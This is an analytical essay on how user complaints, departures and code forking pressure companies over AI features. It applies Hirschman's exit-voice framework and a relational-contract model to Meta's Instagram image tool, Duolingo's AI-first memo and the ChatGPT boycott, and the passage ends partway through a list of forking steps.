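# User backlash and forking as checks on AI feature deployment

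## AI features and the three ways users push back

In July 2026, Meta launched an AI tool that let people generate images from the photos on any adult's public Instagram account unless the owner had opted out. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta dropped the tool three days later, after users, an actor and the Hollywood union SAG-AFTRA objected.

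The tool was an AI feature, meaning a function built on a machine-learning model, usually one that produces text or images, that a developer adds to an existing product. Other examples are chat assistants in web browsers and automatic summaries in email programs. People who dislike such a feature can complain about it or stop using the product. With some software, they can also copy the source code and publish a version without the feature, which programmers call a fork. People disagree about how much these responses change what developers do. A common view is that they work on small projects but hardly at all on firms as large as Meta. The Instagram episode is some evidence against that view, though one case can't settle much.

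### How AI features reach people who did not ask for them

Most AI features arrive in an update. Phones and computers install new versions of programs automatically, and a company can change an online service on its servers without the user installing anything. Someone who joined a photo-sharing site ten years ago may find an image generator in it without having chosen to add one.

Developers also bundle, supplying a feature only together with a product the user already needs. In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta announced more than 30 new AI effects for Instagram Stories and image generation inside WhatsApp chats, with Facebook and Messenger to follow. Meta would have had to attract users to a separate image app one at a time. Bundling also makes a feature harder to refuse. People can ignore a separate app, but someone who doesn't want a bundled feature and finds no setting for it has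 to give up the messages and contacts that came with it.

A default setting applies until somebody changes it. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature stays on until the user turns it off. Both leave the choice with the user, but many people never open the settings because they don't know the option exists, can't find it, or don't care enough to look. Suppose, for illustration, that only one user in twenty ever visits the relevant page. At least 95% of users would then keep the feature if it were opt-out, and at most 5% would get it if it were opt-in, even with identical code and freedom to choose. Usage counts for a feature that was switched on for everyone therefore can't show the developer how many people want it.

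The Instagram function was opt-out, so it applied by default even to people who had never used the tool. Anyone who knew a person's username could generate pictures of their face without asking or notifying them, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Users responded by sharing instructions for switching it off, as the Associated Press reported in WPLG's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) presents the central dispute as whether people should have to opt out of having their faces used or companies should have to obtain consent first. In much of the conflict over AI features, the two sides may likewise agree that the feature can exist but disagree over who has to act to avoid it.

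### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the vocabulary for such conflicts in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He observed that any firm or organisation will at times let its quality slip, and asked how its managers find out and what makes them fix the problem. Customers can stop buying, which he called exit, or try to change the product or the organisation from within, which he called voice and which included everything "from faint grumbling to violent protest". Managers can tell from exit that something has gone wrong, but voice also gives them the reason. Ten thousand cancelled subscriptions might be a response to the price, for example, whereas ten thousand angry messages about an assistant button show managers what users object to.

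Making it easier for customers to leave can weaken the pressure on a provider to improve, because those who leave may be the ones who would have complained most. In Hirschman's best-known example, the Nigerian state railway ran badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The shippers who suffered most from bad service, and would have fought hardest for better trains, moved to the lorries. The railway could count on public money, so the lost revenue hardly affected it. Hirschman saw the same thing in state schools. When a school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones, and the school loses the people best able to point out what went wrong.

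Hirschman argued that being able to leave makes customers less willing to complain but makes their complaints more effective, because managers who know that customers can leave have a reason to listen. If he was right, complaints should have the most influence when leaving is moderately easy, so that users could leave but would rather stay.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes a dissatisfied customer stay and complain before leaving, often in the hope that the product can still be fixed. Loyalty gives the developer time to respond. It also gives weight to threats to leave, because a manager can reasonably take them seriously when they come from a customer of fifteen years.

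Hirschman's doubts about monopoly follow from the same reasoning. A monopolist's customers have every reason to complain because they can't leave, but managers can ignore them because the complaints don't threaten sales. Still, he thought captive customers could sometimes have power. He argued that a monopoly that a few customers can escape can be worse than one that nobody can, because the most critical customers leave and the firm faces less pressure from those who remain. He also thought that members of a political party who have nowhere else to go may put all their energy into influencing it, and may gain more influence than a simple count of votes would predict. The common claim that user pressure fails against dominant platforms repeats his doubts about monopoly but omits his reasons for thinking that captive customers can have power.

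Exit can also fail in a competitive market. If every seller's product has the same fault, each firm replaces the dissatisfied customers it loses with those leaving its rivals, so sales hold steady and managers get no warning. AI features fit this pattern well, because makers of competing browsers, phones and office programs added assistants within the same few years. A user who switches browsers to avoid a chatbot may find that the new browser has one too.

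Later scholars found gaps in Hirschman's scheme. Some objected that people often use exit and voice together. Hirschman accepted this in a 1993 article on East Germany, where the flight of citizens to the West in 1989 led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Others pointed out that he said little about the problem of collective action. A successful protest benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to let others do the protesting. Loyal members may also just keep quiet. All of these points apply to software. The people who told Instagram users how to opt out were using voice against Meta while helping others leave one function, and nobody had to give up Instagram to take part. Opting out is a small, easy form of exit that Hirschman's railway customers did not have.

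Few software firms are strict monopolies, but they can be nearly as hard to leave. A switching cost is whatever a user loses by moving to another product, including money, time, stored data and habits. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is worth very little to someone whose friends aren't on it. A firm has market power when it can worsen its terms or its product without losing many customers. High switching costs and strong network effects are two common sources of market power.

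### Forking as a third course

Users of open-source software can leave the original developers' authority, as in exit, and still keep the product by creating a fork. Hirschman's dissatisfied shippers could move to lorries, but they had to leave the railway behind. A fork is a separate version of a program, made by copying its source code and developing the copy independently. Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build the program.

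The software's licence determines whether users may fork it. *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (Nyman and Lindman, 2013) explains that all open-source licences grant the right to fork, because that right is part of the definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, requires a licence to allow modifications and derived works, and the Free Software Foundation's similar definition includes the freedom to copy, change and distribute a program. This holds for permissive licences such as the MIT licence, which require little more than a copyright notice, and for copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code on the same terms. Some companies publish their code under licences that forbid certain uses, often commercial competition.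 Such code is public but not open source, and whether anyone may fork it depends on the licence's wording. Copyright law forbids copying proprietary code without the owner's permission, so users of Windows or Instagram have only voice and exit.

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes enter it. The original project is upstream of its forks. A downstream fork keeps taking most of its code from upstream and changes only parts, for instance by removing an AI feature from each new release, while a hard fork stops following the original and develops independently.

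The option to fork may matter most when nobody uses it. Nyman, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) argued in *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* that the option alone protects a community against despotic decisions by a project's leader, who has to keep the community's interest in mind. A 2019 essay, *Governance without rules*, applies this point to projects where a single leader has full control, which is efficient but open to abuse. It notes that no project's governance documents list a right to fork, but everyone involved knows that the work could continue elsewhere. This is a stronger form of Hirschman's threat of exit, because the leader could lose contributors to a rival that starts with the same code.

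Nyman and Lindman cite MariaDB and LibreOffice as examples of forks. The original developer of the MySQL database forked it to create MariaDB over worries about its governance and future openness after Sun Microsystems bought it in 2008. Long-term contributors to the OpenOffice suite founded LibreOffice in 2010 because of how OpenOffice was run. Both disputes were about control of a whole project. A single unwanted feature is a smaller grievance and may not motivate enough people to do the work of forking. The right to fork also covers only the code. Nyman and Lindman warn that "possibility does not equal success" because the original keeps its name and reputation, as well as its developers and users unless the fork can win them over.

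### When a retreat counts as a result

User pressure has checked a developer only if the developer did something it would not have done had nobody complained, left or threatened to fork. This test is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened without that pressure, which nobody can observe. A long list of angry posts does not pass the test, nor does an apology that leaves the product unchanged.

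A concession is what the developer grants after users complain. Concessions fall into four grades, from largest to smallest.

| Concession | What the developer does | What a user who takes no action then has |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Removes the feature | No feature |
| Opt-in | Keeps the feature but leaves it off until the user turns it on | No feature |
| Off switch | Adds one setting that disables all AI features in the product | The feature |
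| Change of label or placement | Renames the feature or moves its button | The feature |

The largest step between concessions is from an off switch to opt-in. Opt-in and stronger concessions reach every user, including people who never heard of the dispute. An off switch helps only those who find it, who are likely to be the same people who complained. It therefore appeals to developers who want the complaints to stop and the usage to continue, and it may satisfy many of the complainants too.

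How fully a company withdraws a feature is separate from how much of the product the withdrawal covers. Meta completely withdrew the image generator function that drew on other people's accounts but kept the rest of the generator. Concessions can also be temporary, as when a feature comes back a year later under another name.

Even when a company fully withdraws a feature right after an outcry, the outcry may not be the cause. The feature may have been too expensive to run or had too few users, engineers may have found a security flaw, or a trial may have reached its planned end. The company may also be preparing for a change in the law. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) discusses several quick withdrawals, including a Google Earth feature that lasted one day, alongside a European Union duty to label AI-generated content that was due to start on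 2 August 2026. A company that pulls a feature in the last week of July may be responding to its users or its lawyers, and the dates alone don't show which. The company's own explanation is limited evidence, because crediting "feedback" is easy and sounds better than admitting to a legal risk or a failed feature.

If a developer publicly defends a feature and then reverses course while the law, costs and usage stay the same, complaints are the most likely explanation. Internal documents or the recollections of people who took part in the decision can be stronger evidence, when they exist. If the same firm kept a similar feature that nobody protested against, the protest probably caused the reversal. Most cases offer only some of this evidence, so any conclusion about them has to be a matter of degree.

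Counting public retreats can overstate the effect of user pressure, because complaints did not cause all of them. It can also understate the effect, and this error is harder to correct. A manager who expects an outcry may drop a feature before launch or make it opt-in from the start, and a maintainer who fears a fork may never merge the code. In these cases user pressure works without leaving a public trace, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the retreats that had other causes.

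## Why a company answers complaints

When a customer complains, the company usually already has their money, so it needs a reason to bear the cost of a refund or a fix. Hirschman thought the reason was fear of losing customers. He also thought that weak competition makes customers more likely to complain and companies less likely to listen. But Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) argued in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* that a company with few competitors makes more profit on each customer and so loses more when one leaves. If that holds for software, market power can make a firm more willing to answer complaints, as long as its users have somewhere else to go.

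### A bargain that nobody writes down

Their model describes a market in which at least two firms sell the same product at the same cost. Each customer buys one unit per period and very slightly prefers to stay with the last supplier. Every period has five steps:

1. The firms announce their prices, and the customer chooses one of them.
2. With probability s, the customer gets a worse product than expected, having already paid for it.
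3. The customer can complain, which costs C in time and trouble.
4. If the customer complains, the firm can offer a concession worth B, such as a voucher.
5. The customer stays or commits to a different supplier for the next period.

If these steps happen only once, the firm has already made its only sale to this customer by the fourth step. Any concession would be a pure loss, so it offers nothing. The customer can foresee this and doesn't spend C on complaining. A promise of compensation wouldn't help, because the model assumes that both sides can see the drop in quality but can't prove it to a court.

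A firm that deals with the same customer repeatedly has a reason to keep such a promise. The customer can complain after every bad experience, stay if the firm makes a concession, and leave for good if it doesn't. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings. The threat to leave sustains the agreement, although nobody leaves while the firms keep their promises.

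Two things have to be true for this to work. The concession must be worth the trouble of complaining, so B must be at least C. It must also cost the firm no more than the future profit from keeping the customer. Write p for the price, c for the cost of supplying one unit, and δ for the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. In each future period the firm earns p − c from the customer and expects to pay out sB in concessions, so it keeps its promise if

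δ / (1 − δ) × (p − c − sB) ≥ B

The fraction at the front adds up all the future periods, counting later ones for less. Gans and colleagues then combine the two requirements into a single condition:

δ / (1 − δ(1 − s)) × (p − c) ≥ C

Here p is the price when the concession is C, the smallest that would make complaining worthwhile. When the condition holds, a firm earns enough from a returning customer to afford a concession that compensates the customer for the trouble of complaining.

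An example with invented numbers shows why the profit margin matters. A customer pays for a subscription every year, something goes wrong in one year out of ten, and complaining takes $10 worth of time. The concession must therefore be at least $10 to make complaining worthwhile, which costs the firm an average of $1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the profit from all future years is worth nine times one year's profit. A firm with a margin of $10 expects to keep $9 a year after concessions, which is worth $81 today, so it will pay $10 to keep the customer. A firm with a margin of $2 expects to keep $1 a year, which is worth $9 today, so it would rather lose the customer than pay $10. Its customers know this and leave without complaining.

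Margins tend to be higher where fewer firms compete, so the model implies that concentrated markets have more complaints and more answers to them. As more firms enter, the price falls towards cost, until no firm earns enough from a customer to pay for a concession.

The argument doesn't hold for a monopoly. A customer who leaves the only supplier has to go without the product, so the firm can refuse a concession and expect the customer to come "crawling back". Its margin may be very high, but it doesn't need to spend any of it on keeping customers. In the model, conditions are therefore most favourable for complaints somewhere between one firm and many, much as in Hirschman's reasoning.

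It is less clear how many firms are enough. In the basic model, a customer loses almost nothing by leaving. Gans and colleagues also consider a version in which a customer who rules out one firm faces higher prices from the rest, because fewer sellers are competing for that customer. The threat to leave is then believable only if the concession at stake outweighs the higher price. They conclude that complaints still become more likely as the number of firms falls, but their formula doesn't always give that result. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fault in one period out of ten, customers never complain when there are two firms, because the concession needed to make the threat believable is more than either firm would pay. The conditions for complaints are best with four firms. This matters for software, where switching is often difficult or expensive and a user may have only one realistic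 alternative.

### Airline passengers on Twitter

Airlines are a good place to test the model because each city is a separate market. Delta dominates Atlanta but has only a small share of flights in Charlotte, and its daily punctuality in both cities is public. Gans and colleagues bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that named one of seven large US airlines. After they removed retweets and tweets about Manchester United or sports arenas named after airlines, 3.86 million remained. The version published in an economics journal, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), gives the figure as 4 million.

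For each airline, city and day, the researchers counted the flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were canceled. They also counted the tweets to or about the airline from people whose profiles named that city. About 36% of tweets could be matched to a city this way. Their main analysis covered 82 cities and compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delayed every airline could not produce the result by itself.

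There were more tweets when more of an airline's flights were late or cancelled, especially in cities where it ran a large share of the flights. The table shows how much tweets rose, in standard deviations, when late and cancelled flights rose by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies, here from day to day for one airline in one city.

| Airline's share of the city's flights | Rise in tweets |
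|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0.063 |
| 15–30% | 0.076 |
| 30–50% | 0.117 |
| Over 50% | 0.154 |

The response to a dominant airline was more than twice the response to one with a small share, as the model implies. All of these effects are small, however. Most of what people tweet about airlines has little to do with whether that day's flights were late. Delays accounted for only about half a per cent of the variation in tweets that remained after the researchers allowed for each city's average on each day.

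People stuck in an airport also have time to tweet, which could produce the same pattern even if no one meant to complain. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because tweets that mentioned waiting, delays or cancellations rose about twice as much as other tweets, and very negative tweets rose much more than very positive ones.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman then checked which tweets had received a public reply. They had to leave out US Airways because it had closed its account after a merger. The other six airlines had answered 21.4% of tweets, and 35.7% of those addressed directly to an airline's account, according to *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*. The odds of a reply were about 30% higher when the tweet mentioned a frequent-flier programme. They were about 27% higher when the customer lived in a city where the airline ran between 30% and 50% of flights, and 19%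 higher where it ran more than half.

Customers with more followers were not consistently more likely to get a reply, although the 1% with the most followers had a small advantage. An airline that mainly feared bad publicity should have favoured people with large audiences, so this is some evidence that airlines cared more about the customer's future business. I put more weight on the frequent-flier result than on the one about cities, because staff could see a mention of the programme in the tweet but would have had to look up where the customer lived.

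Airline staff may also have been answering requests for a service that the airline still owed, rather than complaints. The economist Amalia Miller raised this possibility when she discussed the study at a Federal Trade Commission conference, pointing out that airlines encouraged passengers to use Twitter to rebook after a cancellation (Miller, 2016, *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*). She also suggested that cities with a dominant airline might differ from others in age or education, which could affect how readily people tweet. Most broadly, she asked whether complaining disciplines firms at all. The researchers couldn't tell from the airline data, because they measured replies, which could contain a voucher or just an apology, and did not test whether complaints made later flights more punctual.

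### Telephone customers and the regulator

Local telephone service shows a similar pattern. *Can you hear me now?* (Beard, Macher and Mayo, 2015) studied complaints about US telephone companies to the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator. It found fewer complaints in more competitive markets, even after allowing for differences in how customers rated the service. An earlier version, *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, took this as support for Hirschman's view that customers switch instead of complaining as competition grows.

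This explanation depends on what customers can do, whereas Gans and colleagues' depends on what the firm stands to lose. Both imply more complaints in concentrated markets, so counting complaints can't distinguish between them. People may complain more to a dominant company because they are stuck with it, whether or not it listens. The airlines' replies are better evidence for the relational contract because they show how the firms behave. The telephone study adds little on that point, since a regulator can put pressure on a company even when its customers can't leave.

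### From late flights to AI features

Neither study covered software, and an AI feature differs from a late flight in ways that affect the model. A late flight is usually an accident that gains the airline nothing, so a passenger who complains is asking the airline to make up for a failure. In the model, too, faults occur with a fixed probability that no firm controls, and a concession settles the matter. But a company adds an AI feature on purpose because it expects to profit from it, and an unwanted assistant remains a problem for as long as it stays in the product. A user who asks the company to remove it is also asking the company to give up that expected profit.

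Suppose an assistant earns a company an extra $3 per user each year, for instance by persuading people to buy a more expensive plan. At the discount factor used earlier, that is worth $27 today. If a user would leave over the assistant and the company makes another $10 a year from them, it should give up the $27 to keep the other $90. If an equally annoyed user brings in only $2 a year apart from the assistant, the company should refuse, because it would be giving up $27 to keep $18. The more a company expects to earn from a feature, the more valuable a customer has to be for their complaint to change the company's decision.

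People may also react more strongly to a deliberate change. Delays that the airlines reported as their own fault were associated with a larger rise in tweets than delays from causes such as weather, and the stronger response to dominant airlines was statistically significant only for the delays that were their fault. The comparison is loose because even those delays were mostly failures rather than decisions. Still, it suggests that blame affects how much people complain, and a company that has announced a new AI assistant can hardly attribute the change to outside causes.

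Users also disagree about whether an AI feature makes the product worse. Nearly everyone wants their flight to leave on time, but some users like the assistant that others want removed. The company can learn from complaints how strongly some people dislike the assistant, but it won't hear much from those who are content, and they would lose the feature too if the company withdrew it.

Vouchers avoid this problem because each one goes to a single person. They also give each customer a good reason to complain, since nobody gets a voucher for someone else's complaint. A design change affects all users, including those who kept quiet. If removing an assistant is worth $20 to someone, and writing a complaint takes 20 cents' worth of time, complaining is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of removal by at least one percentage point. One post among a hundred thousand is very unlikely to raise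 it that much, which is the collective-action problem that Hirschman's critics raised.

Many people complain anyway. Gans and colleagues accept that some enjoy complaining and others want to alert people to a problem, as the Instagram users who shared opt-out instructions did. But someone who posts for these reasons may not intend to leave. A company that receives a hundred thousand angry posts can't assume it will soon lose a hundred thousand users, and may reasonably discount posts that take almost no effort to write.

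Each additional voucher costs a company money, so a company that issues them has reason to hope that few people ask. Withdrawing a feature costs the same however many people complain, and it becomes easier to justify as more of the complainers are likely to leave. Users therefore have a reason to organise that the airline passengers did not have.

An off switch is closer to a voucher, because the company loses the feature's revenue only from people who turn the feature off. In the example above, the company could offer the switch to the user worth $90 without giving up $27 for each person who would have stayed anyway. Some of those people will use the switch too, but the company usually loses much less than it would by withdrawing the feature. Under the model, a company therefore has more reason to offer an off switch than to remove the feature or make it opt-in.

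Unlike a voucher, though, a design change can leave people better off overall. In a fuller version of the model, Gans and colleagues find that complaints leave people worse off overall when the firm only transfers money to the customer, because the time spent complaining is wasted. Complaints can improve matters only if the firm does something of value in response. Fixing a badly designed assistant would do so if the improvement was worth more than the trouble and the benefits lost by people who liked it as it was.

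The requirement of at least two firms is harder to meet in software than the number of companies suggests. To make a believable threat to leave, a user needs an alternative they would actually prefer to staying. A user with several browsers to choose from can have one. But even when rival products exist, a user can be as stuck as a monopoly's customer if network effects are strong or if all the rivals add similar assistants.

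The comparison between the cost of a concession and the value of keeping a customer also applies to AI features, including those in free products, where advertising revenue takes the place of the price. It predicts a firm's behaviour more precisely than the common claim that large firms ignore their users. A dominant firm with high profits per user has a strong reason to respond to people who can leave and very little reason to respond to those who can't. Within one company, a business customer deciding whether to renew ten thousand licences should therefore get a larger concession than a free user with ten thousand followers, even if both make the same complaint about the same assistant.

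## How many users must leave to change a decision

A company usually ships an AI feature to everybody or to nobody, so it has to compare what the feature earns from the users who stay with what the company loses when others leave. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers and isn't taken from the literature.

### The critical exit share

Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of m on each user, and an AI feature would add g. If a share x of users leave because of the feature, the company earns m + g from everyone else. Shipping the feature pays as long as

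(1 − x)(m + g) > m

which is the same as

x < g / (m + g)

The fraction on the right is the critical exit share, the share of users who must leave before the feature loses the company money. With m = $20 and g = $2, it is about 9%. If m rises to $200, it falls to 1%, because each departure costs the company much more.

The extra profit g depends on what the feature costs to run, which can fall quickly. In Duolingo's AI feature Video Call, language learners practise conversation with a cartoon character. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that each call cost about $0.30 at first and now costs well under a cent. For someone who makes one call a week, the yearly cost fell from about $16 to less than 52 cents. As AI gets cheaper to run, g rises, and more users have to leave before a company has reason to withdraw a feature.

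The value of m is harder to determine for a real company. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) reports net income of $414.1 million in 2025, including a one-time tax benefit of $256.7 million. Without that benefit, the company made about $3 for each of its 52.7 million daily users. But Duolingo would still pay most of its salaries and other costs if some users left, so each departure costs it something closer to its gross profit per daily user, which was about $14. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the service. For a feature that adds $2 per user, the critical exit share is 40% with the first figure and 12% with the second.

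It also matters who leaves. Subscriptions brought in 86% of the money Duolingo received from customers that year, and only 12.2 million people were paying for one at year-end. Losing a thousand subscribers would hurt the company far more than losing a thousand free users.

### Why an off switch is cheap to offer

Now suppose that a share a of users object to the feature and would turn it off if they could. A smaller share x, all of them objectors, would leave if there were no switch. If the switch persuades them all to stay, the company avoids losing x(m + g) but gives up a·g, the feature's earnings from everyone who turns it off. Offering the switch pays when

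x(m + g) > a·g

If 20% of users object, the earlier figures put the company's cost for the switch at $0.40 per user, averaged over all users. The switch saves $0.66 per user if 3% would otherwise leave, but only $0.11 if 0.5% would. It is worth offering only if more than 1.8% would leave.

The table compares the company's options by profit per original user. It assumes that if the feature is opt-in, nobody leaves and one user in twenty turns it on.

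| Company's choice | 0.5% would leave | 3% would leave | 12% would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature without a switch | $21.89 | $21.34 | $19.36 |
| Add an off switch | $21.60 | $21.60 | $21.60 |
| Make the feature opt-in | $20.10 | $20.10 | $20.10 |
| Withdraw the feature | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Even when 12% of users would leave, which is more than the critical exit share, the company does better by adding an off switch than by withdrawing the feature. In this example, withdrawal is better only if more than 8% of all users would leave despite the switch, perhaps because they object to the company's use of AI in general.

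When few people would leave, the company has no financial reason to offer even an off switch. In the first column, one user in five dislikes the feature, but the company still earns the most by ignoring them.

The company also wants only some of the objectors to find the switch. It gains from each one who would otherwise have left, but loses $2 a year on each one who would have stayed anyway. It therefore has a reason to put the switch deep in the settings and mention it mainly to people who threaten to leave.

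### What the calculation leaves out

A feature can damage a company's reputation and put off people who have never used the product. Someone who never joins may cost the company as much as someone who leaves, but doesn't appear in any count of departures. Duolingo calls word of mouth its main source of growth, so an angry user could cost it more than one subscription.

Investors can counter pressure from users. In February 2026, Duolingo announced that it would give up more than $50 million in sales to attract more users, and by the next morning its shares had fallen more than 17% (TribLive, 2026). The fall shows that investors can object when a company gives up income to please its users, though they weren't punishing Duolingo for using less AI, since the same plan gave AI features to more people. If investors also reward a company for adopting AI, managers have a reason to keep a feature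 even after departures exceed the critical exit share.

### When the developer earns nothing from users

For an unpaid maintainer, m is close to zero. The formula then gives a critical exit share of 100%, so no number of ordinary users could make the feature a financial loss by leaving. The developer of a free program such as the e-book manager calibre doesn't lose a sale when someone switches, and may have fewer bug reports to answer.

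A maintainer can still lose contributors, donors and goodwill. In a project with 100,000 users and ten regular contributors who share the work equally, the maintainer might not notice 20,000 users leaving, but if two contributors left, somebody else would have to do a fifth of the work. Some open-source projects do depend on the size of their audience. Firefox's developer, for example, earns money from searches made in the browser.

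The departure of ordinary users should affect an unpaid maintainer less than it affects almost any company, which undercuts the common claim that user pressure works best on small projects. If small projects do give way more often, there must be another reason, such as complaints that the maintainer takes personally, the threat of a fork, or the loss of a few contributors who do much of the work.

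### Duolingo after the "AI-first" memo

In April 2025, Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told employees that the company would be "AI-first". It would stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire more people only if they couldn't automate more of their work. People on social media said they would boycott the app (CX Dive, 2025). In May, Willison (2025) wrote that it was hard to tell whether the backlash was a real threat to the business or the protest of a loud minority.

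According to *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'* (Coacci, 2025), von Ahn responded with a second memo saying that he did not see AI as replacing employees, and in August he insisted that Duolingo had never laid off full-time staff.

Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025) reports that the app had 47.7 million daily users from April to June 2025, the quarter in which the memo appeared. That was 40% more than a year earlier, and paying subscribers rose 37%. Von Ahn told investors that user growth was at the low end of the company's expectations because of what he had said about AI, and that the effect was mainly among younger people in the United States and Canada. If growth would have been 45% without the memo, Duolingo would have had 49.4 million daily users. The memo would then have reduced daily users by about 1.7 million, or 3.5%, counting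 people who never joined as well as those who left. Von Ahn was well placed to know the cause, but a badly worded memo was also easier to admit to investors than a lasting slowdown.

The figures for later quarters help separate the two. Those for quarters before 2026 come from the company's letters and a results announcement by Duolingo (2025). Those for 2026 come from longyield's *Duolingo the owl that chose users* (2026), Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

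| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 34.1 | 59% |
| Q4 2024 | 40.5 | 51% |
| Q2 2025 (the memo appeared in April) | 47.7 | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | over 50 | 36% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.7 | 30% |
| Q1 2026 | 56.5 | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 58.7 | 23% |
| Q3 2026 | 64.9 | 29% |

Growth was slowing before the memo and kept slowing for almost a year after it. In early 2026, Duolingo blamed its larger size and its efforts to make money from free users, such as more adverts and prompts to subscribe. It scaled back those efforts and moved Video Call, an AI feature, to a cheaper subscription, which made it available to about ten times as many people. Growth then recovered. If dislike of AI had been the main cause of the slowdown, giving AI to more people should have made it worse. Duolingo also ran a campaign to bring back lapsed users and made deals with two games,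 so the recovery has several possible causes. I think the memo probably did some damage in the spring of 2025 and had little to do with what followed.

These figures can't show how many people left. Duolingo counts the people who use its app or website each day and averages that number over the quarter, so if a hundred thousand people quit and a hundred thousand others join, the figure stays the same. The counts come from Duolingo's own data, which no outsider has checked.

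The company itself has better evidence. According to Sanders, it runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, comparing users who get a change with users who don't. Such a test can measure quite precisely how many people a new feature drives away, even if none of them complains. It can't measure the effect of a memo, because both groups can read it, so a company may still have little idea what an assistant does to its reputation.

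### The ChatGPT boycott

At the end of February 2026, ChatGPT's developer OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its rival Anthropic had refused to. Users called for a boycott of ChatGPT over the contract, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

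The most widely quoted figure came from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US users deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, a rise of 295%. The share of users who left could still be small. If one user in a thousand deleted the app on Friday, about four in a thousand did so on Saturday.

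One-star reviews rose by 775% on the same day, while the number of people using the app in the United States fell by 13%. Some of that fall may have been the usual difference between a Friday and a Saturday, because Lee also found that daily use was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Even a real fall of 13% would reduce a year's use by only about 0.04% if it lasted one day. It would have to last more than eight months to match the 9% loss in the earlier example over a year.

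*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reported that deletions of the ChatGPT app peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about 200% above the app's average. In April they were still 132% higher than a year earlier, according to Bonifield (2026). But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users by then, so more deletions were to be expected. If the two figures cover the same countries, deletions per user had risen by about 30%.

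ChatGPT was already losing daily users before the boycott. Another analytics firm, Apptopia, tracks daily US users of seven chatbot apps in its monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). By February, ChatGPT's daily users had fallen for four months in a row. Its share of the seven apps' total went from about 45% in January to 42% in February and just under 39% in March, so it fell no faster in the month of the boycott than in the month before. The May brief put its April share at 38%.

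Claude's share rose from about 4% to 10% between February and March. Apptopia's April brief also shows that the whole market grew by 5%, which implies that ChatGPT lost roughly 3% of its daily users that month. Claude therefore gained more users than ChatGPT lost, so some of its new users must have come from other apps, been new to chatbots, or kept using ChatGPT as well.

Downloads of a rival are a poor measure of exit. Huang found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, and many people who install a second chatbot keep the first. Apptopia's July brief reports that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. If a company's income depends on time spent in the app, it loses as much from seven or eight such users as from one who leaves completely.

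ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February (The American Bazaar, 2026) and 1.2 billion by late September (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). It might have grown faster without the boycott, but any lasting loss was small compared with the number of people who joined.

OpenAI still made a concession within days. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Fortune put the contract at $200 million, or about 22 cents per weekly user. If OpenAI made $10 a year from each user, which is only a guess, a lasting loss of about 2% of them would have cancelled out the contract's value, so a fairly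 small exit could have mattered. But Altman gave way before anyone could know how many people would stay away, so he was responding to the threat of a lasting loss or to criticism from people who weren't customers.

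## What it takes to fork a program and keep the fork alive

An unpaid maintainer can cope with losing ordinary users, but may not be able to cope with a fork that takes contributors too. How seriously a maintainer takes that threat depends on how hard the fork would be to run. Copying a program's code takes seconds, but somebody then has to keep the copy working and secure for as long as people use it.

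### From copied code to a program people can install

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own branch of the code, its own infrastructure (a website and mailing lists, for example) and a separate community of developers. A group that wants to publish a program without its AI feature has to do the following:

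1. Check the licence, and prepare to publish the fork's own source code if the licence is copyleft.
2. Copy the code. On GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, this takes one click.
3. Choose a new name if the old one is a trademark. Open-source licences cover copyright, so the group may copy Firefox's code, but it needs permission from Mozilla, Firefox's developer, to call the changed version Firefox.
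4. Remove or disable the feature.
5. Build and sign the program. Building turns source code into something a computer can run, and each operating system needs its own build. A digital signature lets the computer check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since.
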